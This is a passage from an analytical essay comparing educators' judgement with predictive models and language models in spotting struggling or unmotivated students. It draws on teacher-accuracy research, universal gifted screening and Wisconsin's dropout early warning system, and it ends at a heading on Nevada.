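On this evidence, a teacher who knows the two or three most informative facts about a student loses little accuracy by ignoring the rest of the file, at least for long-range predictions. Cantrell and colleagues showed that the pattern holds for many more outcomes, but they used standard methods similar to those in the Challenge, so it may not hold for the newest models. A model that checks every student still has an advantage for students whose files nobody would otherwise open.

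A Dutch competition tested whether data on far more people and newer methods would improve predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which adults would have a child within three years. Some used a survey with outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used government registers covering about 6 million. The competition scored predictions using F1, which is higher when a model identifies more of the people who had a child and wrongly names fewer others.

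The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made high scores easier to achieve, but the register model also did worse when both models made predictions for the same people. A language model trained on life histories written out as text scored 0.57. Predictions based only on answers to a survey question about whether and when people intended to have children scored 0.64.

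Having a child differs from failing a school year, and people presumably have more control over it. Still, the result suggests that a school should ask students about their plans before it buys another year of platform data, since a student like Nora could briefly explain why she stopped logging in.

Better methods help in some cases. For *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany, recorded as sequences of events such as finishing school or changing jobs. The model correctly predicted both a person's next event and their age at the time in 35.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best older method. Most of the gain was in timing, as the gap was much smaller for the type of event alone (61.6 against 58.2 per cent). The data therefore contained information that older models had not used, but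 the new model was still wrong about the event or the age in nearly two-thirds of cases.

### When the data is a story

Perhaps the problem is the database format. Language models can now read a counsellor's notes, a student's essay or a long message from a parent, so nobody has to reduce "my mother ignores me when I need her" to one of four categories. This is the best objection to the missing-facts argument, because reading such text avoids the coarse measurement that hid Hennessey's situation.

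*Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a student's context can be reduced to measured variables. In a study of British children born in 1958, eleven-year-olds wrote essays of about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into 1,536 numbers, added other measures of the writing, and predicted how far the children would get in education by age 33.

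A model built on the essays reached an R² of 0.26, almost as good as one built on teachers' ratings of the same children (0.29). A model based on family background, similar to the Challenge's baseline, reached 0.18, and one that combined the essays, ratings and genetic data reached 0.38. Nobody designed the 1,536 numbers representing each essay to stand for particular facts about a child, yet they captured something that the usual survey questions miss. This result counts against the claim that numbers can't capture context at all.

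But the method did much worse on scholastic motivation, where the essays scored 0.08 and the teachers' ratings 0.09. Language models have improved since then, but Wolfram found little difference between two generations of OpenAI's models. The limit may therefore lie in the essays, because a child can write well about a future job without revealing how much they care about school.

Using chat logs hasn't solved the problem either. *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance* (Dong and Buchakjian-Tweedy, 2026) analysed 16,851 exchanges between university students and an AI tutor. The best model used features of these exchanges to predict assignment scores and was off by 3.02 points on average, compared with 3.14 for guessing the median score for everyone. That difference was small enough to be chance. More than 90 per cent of the students scored above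 90, so the model had little variation to explain. Even so, the lowest-scoring quarter accounted for 62 per cent of its total error, so this is another model that did worst on the students who may most need help.

A language model that reads written accounts well saves the school from coding a student's context into variables, but someone still has to produce the account. *Edustories* (2026) tests language models on classroom case studies. Each model receives a description of the situation, the student's background and what the teacher did, and predicts whether the teacher's response worked. Before the model receives a case study, a person has already noticed the student, learned the background and decided which details to write down.

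An AI system could message Nora to ask why she has stopped logging in. That might work, and some students might tell a chatbot things they would hide from a teacher, but others would only say they were busy. Better data and models have therefore weakened the argument that AI systems lack relevant facts, and will probably weaken it further. The argument still holds for facts that arise after the last update, that matter to only a few students, or that students share only with someone they trust.

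### What the behaviour means

Suppose the school does learn that Nora takes her brother to school every morning. One teacher might see this as a burden her parents should carry, but in Nora's family it may be an ordinary duty, and she may be proud of it. The attendance record is consistent with both interpretations, even though they lead to different responses.

Geneva Gay, an American education scholar, describes culturally responsive teaching as using students' cultural knowledge, experiences and ways of communicating to teach them better. In *Preparing for Culturally Responsive Teaching* (2002), she discusses a style of participation in some African American communities in which listeners respond aloud to a speaker. A teacher who doesn't know the style may take it for rudeness. Software that counts interruptions would misclassify it in the same way, even though the student calling out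 may be the most engaged person in the room.

Adding ethnicity or home language to the model is a poor remedy. The model would be fitted to what calling out usually means among students from one group, and would then apply that average to a quiet student's single outburst. Culturally responsive teachers are supposed to find out how a particular student and family see things, which takes conversation. Nothando Magagula, head of AI at Standard Bank, made a similar point in remarks reported by TimesLIVE, asking what it means to call someone in class disengaged. She grew up in a township and said such a pupil might be hungry, struggling at home or unaware of the opportunities open to them.

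One objection is that educators simplify too. A teacher who calls a student lazy is explaining her behavior with a single variable, and a teacher from a different background may misread Nora as badly as the software does. So a decision does not take account of context simply because a person made it. The objection is weaker against relying on an educator who asks Nora what is going on and is willing to change their mind. Evidence is needed on how often educators do this and how accurate they are.

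Better models could also weaken the argument about meaning. A language model that reads Nora's own explanation has much more information than a model that counts her absences. But even a complete description of her mornings would not settle whether the school should treat them as a problem to fix or as a commitment to work around. That is a question of value. Nora, her mother and the school may answer it differently, and data cannot show whose answer should count.

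### From a group to one student

If the school's system is well calibrated, about 34 of every 100 students with Nora's score of 0.34 will fail the year, but the score can't show whether she will be one of them. Better variables would reduce that uncertainty but not remove it, because some students with identical records would still have different outcomes.

A school can still use group statistics when deciding about individual students. A teacher who says "students like her usually recover by Easter" is also using a group statistic, with a smaller sample and no written record. A one-in-three risk may be a good reason to offer Nora an hour of tutoring, since little is lost if she doesn't need it.

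A risk estimate is a bad reason to move Nora to a lower set or to write "at risk" in a file that follows her to college. Those decisions treat the risk as a fact about Nora, so they need evidence about her, such as her work and her own account. The argument against relying on the estimate is therefore stronger for more consequential decisions.

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about students to improve their learning. In *Learning Analytics: Ethical Issues and Dilemmas* (2013), Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo argued that a student's identity and performance change over time, so an institution should treat its data as a temporary picture of the student. They also argued that higher education needs to use data.

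### When measurement changes the student

Suppose Nora finds out that the platform counts logins. She could improve her label by opening it every evening and leaving it running while she cooks dinner. Her teachers may also see "low engagement" beside her name and stop calling on her. She would then speak less in lessons, which would make the label seem right.

In an example from the U.S. Department of Education, a system uses incomplete data or biased assumptions to speed up the curriculum for some students and slow it down for others, which could widen achievement gaps. The software would have caused the slower group to cover less material, but next year's data would seem to confirm that they needed a slower pace.

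Neil Selwyn, a sociologist of education, raised this concern as part of a broader critique in *What's the Problem with Learning Analytics?* (2019). He warned that learning analytics systems can become a means of surveillance, and that students and teachers may start changing their behavior to score well on the measures. He also worried that the systems leave people less able to make their own informed decisions.

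More data doesn't solve this problem, because it gives students and staff more measures to react to. Richer inputs, such as essays, don't solve it either. The children in Wolfram's study had no reason to think that an essay about being 25 would affect their schooling. If schools used such essays to allocate places or money, parents would soon pay for coaching, and the essays would become less predictive.

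Students can mislead human judgement too, by looking attentive when a teacher walks past. A school can lower the stakes, though. Nora has little reason to fake her logins if they only prompt a conversation, but much more if they decide whether she keeps a grant.

### Someone who can answer for it

Suppose a model had every relevant fact, predicted perfectly and did not change students' behaviour. If it recommended that Nora lose her place on a course and the school removed her automatically, she could still reasonably object that nobody had listened to her or would take responsibility for the decision.

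This argument is moral, so improved accuracy can't weaken it. A chatbot could explain its recommendation clearly to Nora and revise it when she supplied new facts. But it can't be at fault if it treats her unfairly, and it has no job or professional standing to lose. Nora needs to be able to argue with a person who has the authority to change the outcome. Slade and Prinsloo similarly hold that students should take part in learning analytics as agents, and not merely supply the data.

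Following this argument harms students if the educator makes worse decisions than the model. Nora might prefer a correct decision from a machine to a wrong one from someone who knows her, and it would be odd to tell her that the wrong one respected her more. But a school doesn't have to choose between them, because an educator can use an accurate prediction as evidence and remain responsible for what the school does with it.

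A school may also struggle to find one person who both knows the student and can answer for the decision. The head of year can answer for it but may have met Nora only twice, while her form tutor sees her every morning but can't overrule anyone. Unless the two talk before the decision takes effect, the head of year will have to answer to Nora for it without knowing her or having heard from the tutor who does.

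## Do educators judge motivation and need better than a model?

Teachers judge their students' achievement fairly well but their motivation badly, so Nora's form tutor may misjudge how motivated she is despite seeing her every morning. Researchers have tested such judgements for decades by asking teachers to rate their students, then comparing the ratings with test scores or with what the students say about themselves. Nearly all these studies involve classroom teachers, so the results may overstate how accurately a head of year would judge a student they have met twice.

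### Achievement

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of teachers' judgments by the correlation (r) between their ratings and students' scores, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012), in *Accuracy of Teachers' Judgments of Students' Academic Achievement*, pooled 75 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.63 and a median of 0.53. Individual results ranged from −0.03 to 0.84, according to *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy*, so some teachers' ratings were almost unrelated to students' scores while others tracked them closely.

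Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, brought the total to 122 studies and almost 86,000 students, and found a correlation of 0.58 between teachers' ratings and students' test scores. Random error in both the ratings and the tests lowers the correlation, so teachers' misjudgment doesn't explain all of the shortfall from 1. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the test). With the average reliabilities in Kaufmann's data, that is 0.58 / √(0.89 × 0.86), or about 0.66. Her fuller method gave 0.65.

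If a teacher's ratings and students' scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the teacher puts a random pair of students in the right order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A class of 30 has 435 such pairs.

| Correlation | Pairs in the right order, out of 435 | Of the ten students rated lowest, how many really are in the lowest ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | about 218 | 3 or 4 |
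| 0.25 (typical for motivation) | about 252 | about 4 |
| 0.6 (typical for achievement) | about 307 | about 6 |
| 1 | 435 | 10 |

A teacher who offers extra lessons to the ten students she rates lowest will reach about six of the ten who would score lowest on a test. That is much better than guessing, though about four students who need the lessons don't get them.

Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller found that teachers judge students more accurately when they know which test the researchers will use and when the question is specific. For example, "How many of these fractions problems will she get right?" is a better question than "How good is she at maths?" The subject seems to matter little, since Kaufmann found almost the same accuracy for language and mathematics.

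A high correlation can also hide an error that matters for support. A teacher who overestimates every student's score by ten marks still has a correlation of 1, because she has the order right. If her school gives tutoring to anyone below 50 marks, she will overlook the students who would score between 40 and 50. Urhahne and Wijnia (2021), in *A review on the accuracy of teacher judgments*, reviewed 40 years of research and found that teachers tend to overestimate students' results on standardised tests.

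### Motivation and emotion

No test can serve as the standard for measuring motivation, so researchers compare the teacher's rating with the student's own. Beck, Dutke and Utesch (2025), in *Why do teachers and students (dis-)agree in judging student motivation?*, asked 19 teachers to rate their students' motivation for a particular subject and 447 secondary students to rate their own. The correlation was 0.24. *Seeing eye to eye on student motivation* (2026) asked 212 teachers and 5,514 students a similar question about school in general, and agreement was again weak, at 0.26. At these correlations, a teacher who picks out the ten least motivated students in a class will find about four of the ten who rate themselves lowest, while choosing ten students at random would find three or four.

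Teachers also find it hard to judge students' feelings. Zurbriggen, Nusser and colleagues (2023), in *Teachers' judgment accuracy of students' subjective well-being in school*, compared 432 teachers' ratings with the reports of 2,592 sixth-graders and found low to moderate accuracy. They cite Urhahne and Wijnia's conclusion that teachers judge a student's academic self-concept, her view of her own ability, more accurately than her emotions. Self-concept is easier to see in behavior, such as whether she volunteers an answer.

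Most of the gap can't be explained by students misjudging their own motivation or by the crudeness of measuring it with a single question. Even if the teacher's and student's ratings each had a reliability of only 0.6, correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.42, still well below the figure for achievement. In *What Do Teachers Think About Their Students’ Inclusion?*, Venetz, Zurbriggen and Schwab (2019) split teachers' ratings of 329 eighth-graders into a part shared with the students' own reports and a larger part specific to the teachers.

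Beck and colleagues found that students' ratings depended mostly on their goals, such as wanting to master the subject, while teachers gave too much weight to grades. Zurbriggen and colleagues review other research with similar findings, in which teachers tended to give a student similar ratings for achievement, motivation and emotion, while students distinguished between the three. Südkamp, Praetorius and Spinath, in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy concerning consistent and inconsistent student profiles*, also found that teachers saw students' mixtures of ability, motivation and anxiety as more consistent than they were.

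Such a teacher would probably assume that Amir, the bored classmate who gets every problem right, is keen because his marks are good. Software that learned to treat correct answers as a sign of engagement would make the same mistake, and having the teacher review its judgments wouldn't catch it.

*Seeing eye to eye on student motivation* found that neither teaching experience nor acquaintance with the student made a significant difference to how well teachers and students agreed about the student's motivation. Teachers and students each answered only one question, so I wouldn't treat this as proof that knowing a student is useless. But it weakens the argument that educators judge motivation well because they know their students.

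Models have not done noticeably better than educators. Wolfram's results for scholastic motivation convert to correlations of about 0.30 for teachers' ratings and 0.28 for a language model's analysis of the same children's essays. This is only one comparison, and the essay wasn't about school, so a model with better material might outperform teachers. For now, neither source is accurate enough to justify writing "unmotivated" in a student's file.

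### Errors that fall on particular students

Teachers' misjudgements can affect some groups of students more than others. *Seeing eye to eye on student motivation* found that teachers tended to underestimate boys and students with a migration background. Beck and colleagues also found that teachers saw students with a migration background as less motivated. Zurbriggen and colleagues found that a student's gender, special educational needs and achievement helped predict where the teacher's view differed from the student's.

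Bias is hard to prove from a gap between groups, because the groups may differ on what the teacher is judging. In *Who believes in me?*, Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge (2016) addressed this problem using a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002, in which each student's maths and reading teachers separately said how much education they expected the student to complete. Teachers expected a four-year degree for 58 per cent of white students and 37 per cent of black students. When the researchers compared students in the same school with similar family backgrounds, grades and test scores, that gap disappeared.

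They then compared the two teachers' answers about the same student. Their model, slightly simplified, is:

expectation = subject + student + teacher's qualifications + δ × mismatch + error

The "student" term covers everything fixed about the student, including ability and drive, whether or not anyone measured it. It is the same for both teachers, so subtracting one teacher's answer from the other's removes it and leaves δ, the effect of having a teacher of a different race or sex. Non-black teachers had significantly lower expectations of black students than black teachers did, and the difference was larger for black boys and among maths teachers.

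Black teachers may have been too optimistic, or the others too pessimistic; the comparison doesn't show which forecasts were more accurate. Either way, how the school judged a black student's prospects depended partly on which teacher she had. In a summary for the Upjohn Institute, Gershenson and colleagues stress that such biases are generally unintentional. A teacher therefore can't be expected to notice and correct her own.

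### Students whom nobody referred

Many schools assess a student for a programme only after an adult nominates them. Universal screening instead gives every student the same short test. The best evidence on the difference comes from gifted education, where teachers find it hard to judge students' abilities. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (2016) pooled 33 studies of how well teachers judge intelligence, giftedness and similar abilities, and found a mean correlation of 0.43 between their judgments and students' measured abilities.

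Card and Giuliano (2015), in *Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students*, studied a large American school district that changed how it chose children for its gifted programme. Until 2005, parents or teachers referred a child, and a district psychologist gave an IQ test. The child needed 130 points, or 116 if she was learning English or received free or reduced-price school lunches. Black and Hispanic children made up 60 per cent of third-graders but 28 per cent of those in the gifted programme.

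Money as well as judgement affected which children qualified, because parents could skip the queue by hiring a private psychologist, typically for $700 to $1,000 in 2013. A fifth of the children who qualified under the higher threshold did so with a private test, compared with fewer than 1 per cent under the lower one.

In spring 2005 the district gave every second-grader a non-verbal test that took less than an hour, and made the high scorers eligible for an IQ test. It did not change the IQ thresholds. The share of third-graders in the gifted programme rose by 2.2 percentage points, from 3.3 per cent. Among children subject to the lower threshold it nearly tripled, rising by 2.9 points from 1.5 per cent. In similar schools elsewhere in the state, the share hardly changed.

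The newly identified children were disproportionately poor, black or Hispanic, and the old system had also under-referred girls. Their IQ scores were distributed much like those of the children whom adults would have referred anyway, and they seemed to benefit from the programme at least as much. The peer-reviewed version, *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (2016), reaches the same conclusion. The National Association for Gifted Children has recommended universal screening in its standards since 2019, according to *Universal Screening for Gifted Education From Evidence to Implementation* (2025).

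This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on educators to notice who needs something. But an early warning system wouldn't necessarily do as well as the district's test. The test measured something close to what the programme required, whereas logins measure motivation much less directly. People also stayed involved. The screening only decided which children they looked at, while psychologists gave the IQ tests and the district still took account of parents and teachers before it placed a child.

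The screening was expensive because district staff had to give about 1,300 extra IQ tests after the first round. At roughly three hours each, the tests took nearly 4,000 hours. The district cut the overtime budget in 2007 and later suspended the screening. By 2011 the share of third-graders in the programme had returned to its starting level.

### Experts against formulas

Screening collects new information, but schools also have to combine the information they already hold, and a person may not be the best choice for this. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who weighed each case in their heads with formulas that gave every fact a fixed weight. He found that the formulas nearly always did at least as well.

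In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) brought together 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Formulas kept their advantage over more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. This gives me reason to doubt that a conversation with Nora would put everything right, though I find that view tempting.

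Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. Kaufmann describes the lens model, which breaks a judge's accuracy into parts. Leaving out a term for more complicated uses of the evidence, it comes to:

accuracy ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Rₑ is how well the available facts can predict the outcome, G is how closely the judge's weighting of those facts matches the best weighting, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies their own weighting. A teacher with excellent knowledge (G = 0.95), facts that predict moderately well (Rₑ = 0.7) and decent consistency (Rₛ = 0.8) would have an accuracy of 0.53. A formula that used the same facts and her own weights, but applied them identically every time, would reach 0.67.

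Meehl allowed for an exception when someone knows a fact that is too rare to be included in the formula but settles the matter. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula.

### How many broken legs does a school see?

Schools certainly come across relevant facts that no database holds, such as the death of Bella's father. We can't estimate how common such cases are from the study by Lundberg and colleagues, because they sought out many families for whom the prediction had failed.

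Troubles that are each rare can together affect many students. If ten kinds of trouble each affected 2 per cent of students in a year, independently of one another, about 18 per cent of students would have at least one, or five or six in a class of 30. The true share would be lower, because illness, debt and eviction tend to affect the same families. Most troubles are also less decisive than a broken leg. A parent's job loss makes a bad year more likely, but plenty of students whose parents lose their jobs pass everything.

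People who can make exceptions to a model's predictions tend to make too many. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether 75 of 100 students will pass the year. The head of year knows a decisive fact about five of the 25 students it gets wrong, and changing only those predictions raises the total to 80. If she then reverses another twenty on a hunch, and the model was right about fifteen of them, the total falls to 70. If wrongly predicting a pass and wrongly predicting a fail are equally harmful, her reversals help only when the model is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks.

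But I think the comparison with formulas leaves out the most useful thing an educator can learn. In Meehl's example, the only question is whether the professor will go to the cinema, whereas a school has to decide how to help Nora. The early shift may barely change her chance of failing but completely change what would help. Tutoring before school wouldn't help her, but a place in a breakfast club for her brother might. Facts like this are common, and even an undramatic one can determine which support to choose.

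### Correcting a teacher in one direction

The Netherlands combines teachers' judgement with test results without deciding which is better. In the last year of primary school, when children are about twelve, the school recommends a level of secondary education based on what the teacher has seen over several years. The children also take a standardised test. If the test points to a higher level than the recommendation, the school must raise the recommendation, unless it can explain why that would not be in the child's interest. A lower score does not change the recommendation. Until the 2023–24 school year, schools only had to reconsider after a higher score, and could then leave the recommendation as it was.

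The rule protects a child whose teacher has underestimated her, which is the error that research on migration background and race gives most reason to fear. It also protects a child who tests badly because she is having a bad morning, but it does not correct for a teacher who overestimates a child.

Always taking the higher of the teacher's and the test's placements would put some children in a level that is too hard for them, because a test can also err upwards. If the teacher and the test are equally accurate, with independent errors that average zero, this rule would place the average child above her true level by about 0.56 of the standard deviation of those errors (1/√π). That risk seems reasonable if children can move down later more easily than they can move up, but not if struggling at the higher level puts them off school.

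A similar rule could work for support. Either a high risk score or a teacher's concern would be enough to start a conversation with a student, even if the other gave no cause for worry. The classmate who copies his answers and scores 0.12 might then be noticed. The school would also have more false alarms, so the rule better suits support that takes little time or money to provide than support with few places.

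### What each one knows

A model covers students whom no adult has thought about this term, and it applies the same weights throughout the week. It also draws on what happened to thousands of earlier students, which a teacher remembers only in part.

Educators can find out why a student has changed and what kind of help the student would accept. They can also use data well when it reaches them in time. In a dissertation on teachers' judgements, Zhu found that judgements were far more accurate among teachers whose students answered questions in class with clickers, handsets that show the teacher every student's response.

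An educator's contribution depends heavily on what the school asks for. A form tutor who has to rate Nora's motivation from one to five will rely on her grades, which the model already has, and perhaps also on assumptions about families like hers. The school would do better to ask the tutor what has changed in Nora's life this term, how the tutor knows, and whether anyone has asked Nora.

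## What happens when risk scores steer access to support?

An early warning system predicts something Nora's school will record anyway, such as whether she passes the year, without having to judge whether she is motivated. Anyone can later compare the prediction with the result, so the system is easier to test than an engagement detector. But even with an accurate prediction of failure, a school still has to decide whom to help and how.

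In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) trace the spread of early warning systems in the United States to the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which led schools to collect more data. Two pilot studies in Chicago and Philadelphia in 2007 then showed that attendance, behaviour and course marks could identify students at high risk of dropping out. By 2014–15, 52 per cent of respondents to a federal survey said they had some version of an early warning system.

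### From records to a risk score

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Its most important scores were for eighth-graders, who are about to enter high school. The state's Department of Public Instruction based these scores on the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. For the 2020–21 scores, these were students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

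An algorithm searched those old records for patterns that separated students who had graduated on time from those who hadn't. It could use more than 40 features, including test scores, family income, race and school size. The department then used the resulting model to estimate each current student's probability of graduating on time. Because the model had learned only from students at least five years older, its estimates would not reflect any later changes in the schools.

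The department turned each probability into a label by comparing it with a threshold of 0.785, allowing a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Students were labeled high risk if their whole range fell below the threshold (a score below about 0.755), low risk if it lay above the threshold (a score above about 0.815), and moderate risk otherwise. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes how schools received a list twice a year with the labels shown in red, yellow and green beside students' names.

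Perdomo and colleagues report that the department chose the 0.785 cutoff to get a suitable balance of students across the three risk labels. The cutoff doesn't mark any change in a student's life. About 11 per cent of students came out as high risk and 6 per cent as moderate.

Timing involves a similar trade-off. *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) points out that predictions improve as a university term goes on, but leave less time for help to work. A system that waits for Nora's mock exam results will be more accurate than one that relies on her October attendance, but by then she may have only weeks to catch up.

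### What moving the threshold does

In a hypothetical school system with 1,000 students, 100 will fail the year if nothing changes. The early warning system flags 70 of those 100, along with 135 of the other 900. Staff therefore receive 205 alerts, of which only 70, or 34 per cent, are correct. They receive no alert for the other 30 students who will fail.

The system flags 70 per cent of the students who will fail and only 15 per cent of the rest, but most of its alerts are wrong because the second group is nine times as large. If 300 of the 1,000 students were going to fail, the same system would flag 210 of them and 105 others, and two-thirds of its alerts would be correct. A vendor's figures from a district where many students fail can therefore make a product look much more precise than it will be in a school where few do.

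The school can raise or lower the threshold. The table shows what would happen if each group's risk scores followed a bell curve with the same spread.

| Threshold | Students flagged | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 92 | 47 (51%) | 45 | 53 |
| Original | 205 | 70 (34%) | 135 | 30 |
| Lower | 355 | 85 (24%) | 270 | 15 |

Lowering the threshold halves the number of missed students, from 30 to 15, but adds 150 alerts. Only one in ten of those extra alerts is correct, no better than picking students at random. If each alert leads to a fifteen-minute conversation, staff need about 23 hours at the higher threshold, 51 at the original and 89 at the lower.

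No statistical method can determine which of these rows is best, because that depends on how bad each error is. If an alert leads to a friendly conversation, a false alarm takes a quarter of an hour, so a school with enough staff could reasonably choose the lowest threshold. If an alert moves a student to an easier course, false alarms do real harm and the highest threshold looks better, if the school should use a score for that at all. If an alert is meant to detect risk of self-harm, a student it misses could die.

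Overall accuracy is a poor guide, as it is with engagement detectors. A system that never flagged anyone would classify 900 of the 1,000 students correctly, compared with 835 at the original threshold.

### High risk doesn't mean likely to benefit

Suppose the school has 50 tutoring places. The obvious policy is to give them to the 50 students with the highest risk scores, but the score answers the wrong question. What the school wants to know about a student with record x is:

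benefit(x) = P(pass | tutoring, x) − P(pass | no tutoring, x)

A risk score estimates, at most, how likely a student is to do well or badly without a tutor, and it contains no information about how the student would do with one.

Say the 50 students at the top of the list have an 80 per cent risk of failing, mostly because they rarely come to school. Tutoring lowers their risk to 78 per cent, so tutoring all 50 produces one extra pass. Another 50 students further down the list have a 35 per cent risk. They attend every day but fell behind in algebra. Tutoring lowers their risk to 15 per cent and produces ten extra passes. Someone still has to help the first group, but with transport, medical care or whatever else they need to get to school.

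A school might still decide to support the students in the most trouble first, even if fewer students pass as a result. That is a defensible view about fairness, and staff should argue for it openly, because ranking students by risk puts it into practice without anyone having to state it.

Past support can also distort risk scores, because the old records show how students did with whatever help they received at the time. If students with poor attendance used to get an excellent mentor and most of them passed, a model trained on those years will associate poor attendance with little risk of failing. If the school then gives mentors only to students with high risk scores, it will take mentors away from students who needed them to pass.

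To estimate the benefit of support, a school needs to compare similar students who did and didn't receive it, preferably chosen by lottery. At a minimum, it needs a record of who received what. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Wisconsin never systematically collected data on how schools responded to its risk scores, and gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on them.

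### Did Wisconsin's scores work?

The scores predicted graduation fairly well. Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later outcomes. Nearly 97 per cent of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high risk. The model's AUC was 0.80 (chance would give 0.5), lower than the 0.86 its designer had originally estimated.

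At these rates, about 110 of every 1,000 students were labelled high risk, and a little over 33 of them didn't graduate on time. Roughly 35 students labelled moderate or low risk also didn't graduate on time. On these rounded figures, around two-thirds of the high-risk labels were false alarms, and only about half of the students who didn't graduate on time had been labelled high risk.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the label helped students graduate. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just on either side of a threshold, because labelled students as a whole were already in more trouble than unlabelled ones. A student whose adjusted score is 0.784 is practically the same as one at 0.786, but only the first is labelled high risk. If students just below the threshold graduate more often than those just above it, the label is the likely reason.

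Students just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than students just outside it. That would be a large effect, about the size of the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But the comparison included only 1,888 students, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Being classed as moderate rather than low risk was associated with a gain of 2.2 points, which was just as uncertain.

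This method can only detect effects that begin at the threshold. A counsellor who looks at the number as well as the colour will probably treat students scoring 0.784 and 0.786 alike, and the comparison won't show any help she gives to both. Perdomo and colleagues analysed only the districts that logged in to see the scores at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total, so schools ignoring the system altogether can't explain the weak result. Some schools, though, may have looked at the list and had nothing to offer the students on it.

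### Helping schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues compared two new models, training both on about 160,000 students and testing them on 40,000 more. One used all the data, including each student's marks, absences and family income. The other used only data about the student's surroundings, such as the school's average maths score and the district's median income, so it gave everyone in the same surroundings the same score.

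Of the 11 per cent of students whom the full model ranked most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time. The figure was 68 per cent for the model that used no data about individual students. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. If an intervention adds five points to the chance of graduating for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping 100 students from either list would produce five extra graduates. A state could then skip the individual scores and send resources to the schools with the most dropouts, where it could also fund improvements that students share, such as smaller classes.

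The argument depends on everyone gaining the same five points. Suppose instead that, of the students who would not graduate without help, one in eight graduates with it. The full model's list contains 39 such students per 100 and the school-based list 32, so the first would produce about 4.9 extra graduates per 100 students listed and the second 4.0. On that assumption individual scores are useful, but a state would still have to decide whether increasing the number of extra graduates by about a fifth justifies collecting such detailed data on every child.

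Targeting schools also overlooks struggling students in successful ones. Perdomo and colleagues found that 10 per cent of students in their test set were outside the school-based high-risk group even though the full model put their chance of graduating below 90 per cent. They suggest that counsellors in successful schools have fewer students in difficulty and more time for each, which may be true on average but won't help a student whose counsellor hasn't noticed her.

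Wisconsin suits the school-based approach unusually well, because its poorest students are concentrated in a few urban districts. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 per cent of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would hold in a place like New York City.

Some of the students the system scored had reached a similar view without the statistics. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), one student who had attended schools on Milwaukee's north side was startled that an algorithm used race to predict students' futures. The student thought the state should stop labelling children and use the information to improve conditions in "higher-risk" areas.

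### False alarms and race

The system used race as an input, and its error rates differed by race. In April 2023, Todd Feathers reported in The Markup that the department's own analysis had found a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. PBS Wisconsin quoted the department's defence that the system uses the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, noted that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, had used the case to argue that civil rights laws were failing to protect students from discrimination.

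Perdomo and colleagues found a disparity that seems to point the other way. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80 per cent, white students received a score of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. Both scores are labelled red, but a counsellor who starts with the lowest scores will reach the white students first, even though the two groups are equally at risk.

Both findings can be true because "false-alarm rate" has two meanings. It can be the share of flagged students who go on to graduate, or the share of graduates who were flagged. The imaginary groups below have graduation rates close to those of Wisconsin's Black and white students in 2019–20.

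| | Group with 75% graduating | Group with 94% graduating |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, did not graduate | 175 | 20 |
| Flagged, graduated | 225 | 40 |
| Share of flagged students who graduated | 56% | 67% |
| Share of graduates who had been flagged | 30% | 4% |

A flag is more reliable in the first group, yet a student there who will graduate is seven times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. The department's 42-point gap is probably a difference in how many eventual graduates were flagged, since a gap that large in the share of flags that were wrong would be hard to reconcile with the scores that Perdomo and colleagues examined.

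The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Black students wrongly labelled red lose little if the label brings them an hour with a counsellor. If the label lowers a teacher's expectations, it adds to a problem that Gershenson and colleagues found in teachers' forecasts made without any software. The Markup's reporters feared the second outcome, but nobody collected the data that would show which was more common.

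### Nevada attaches money to a score

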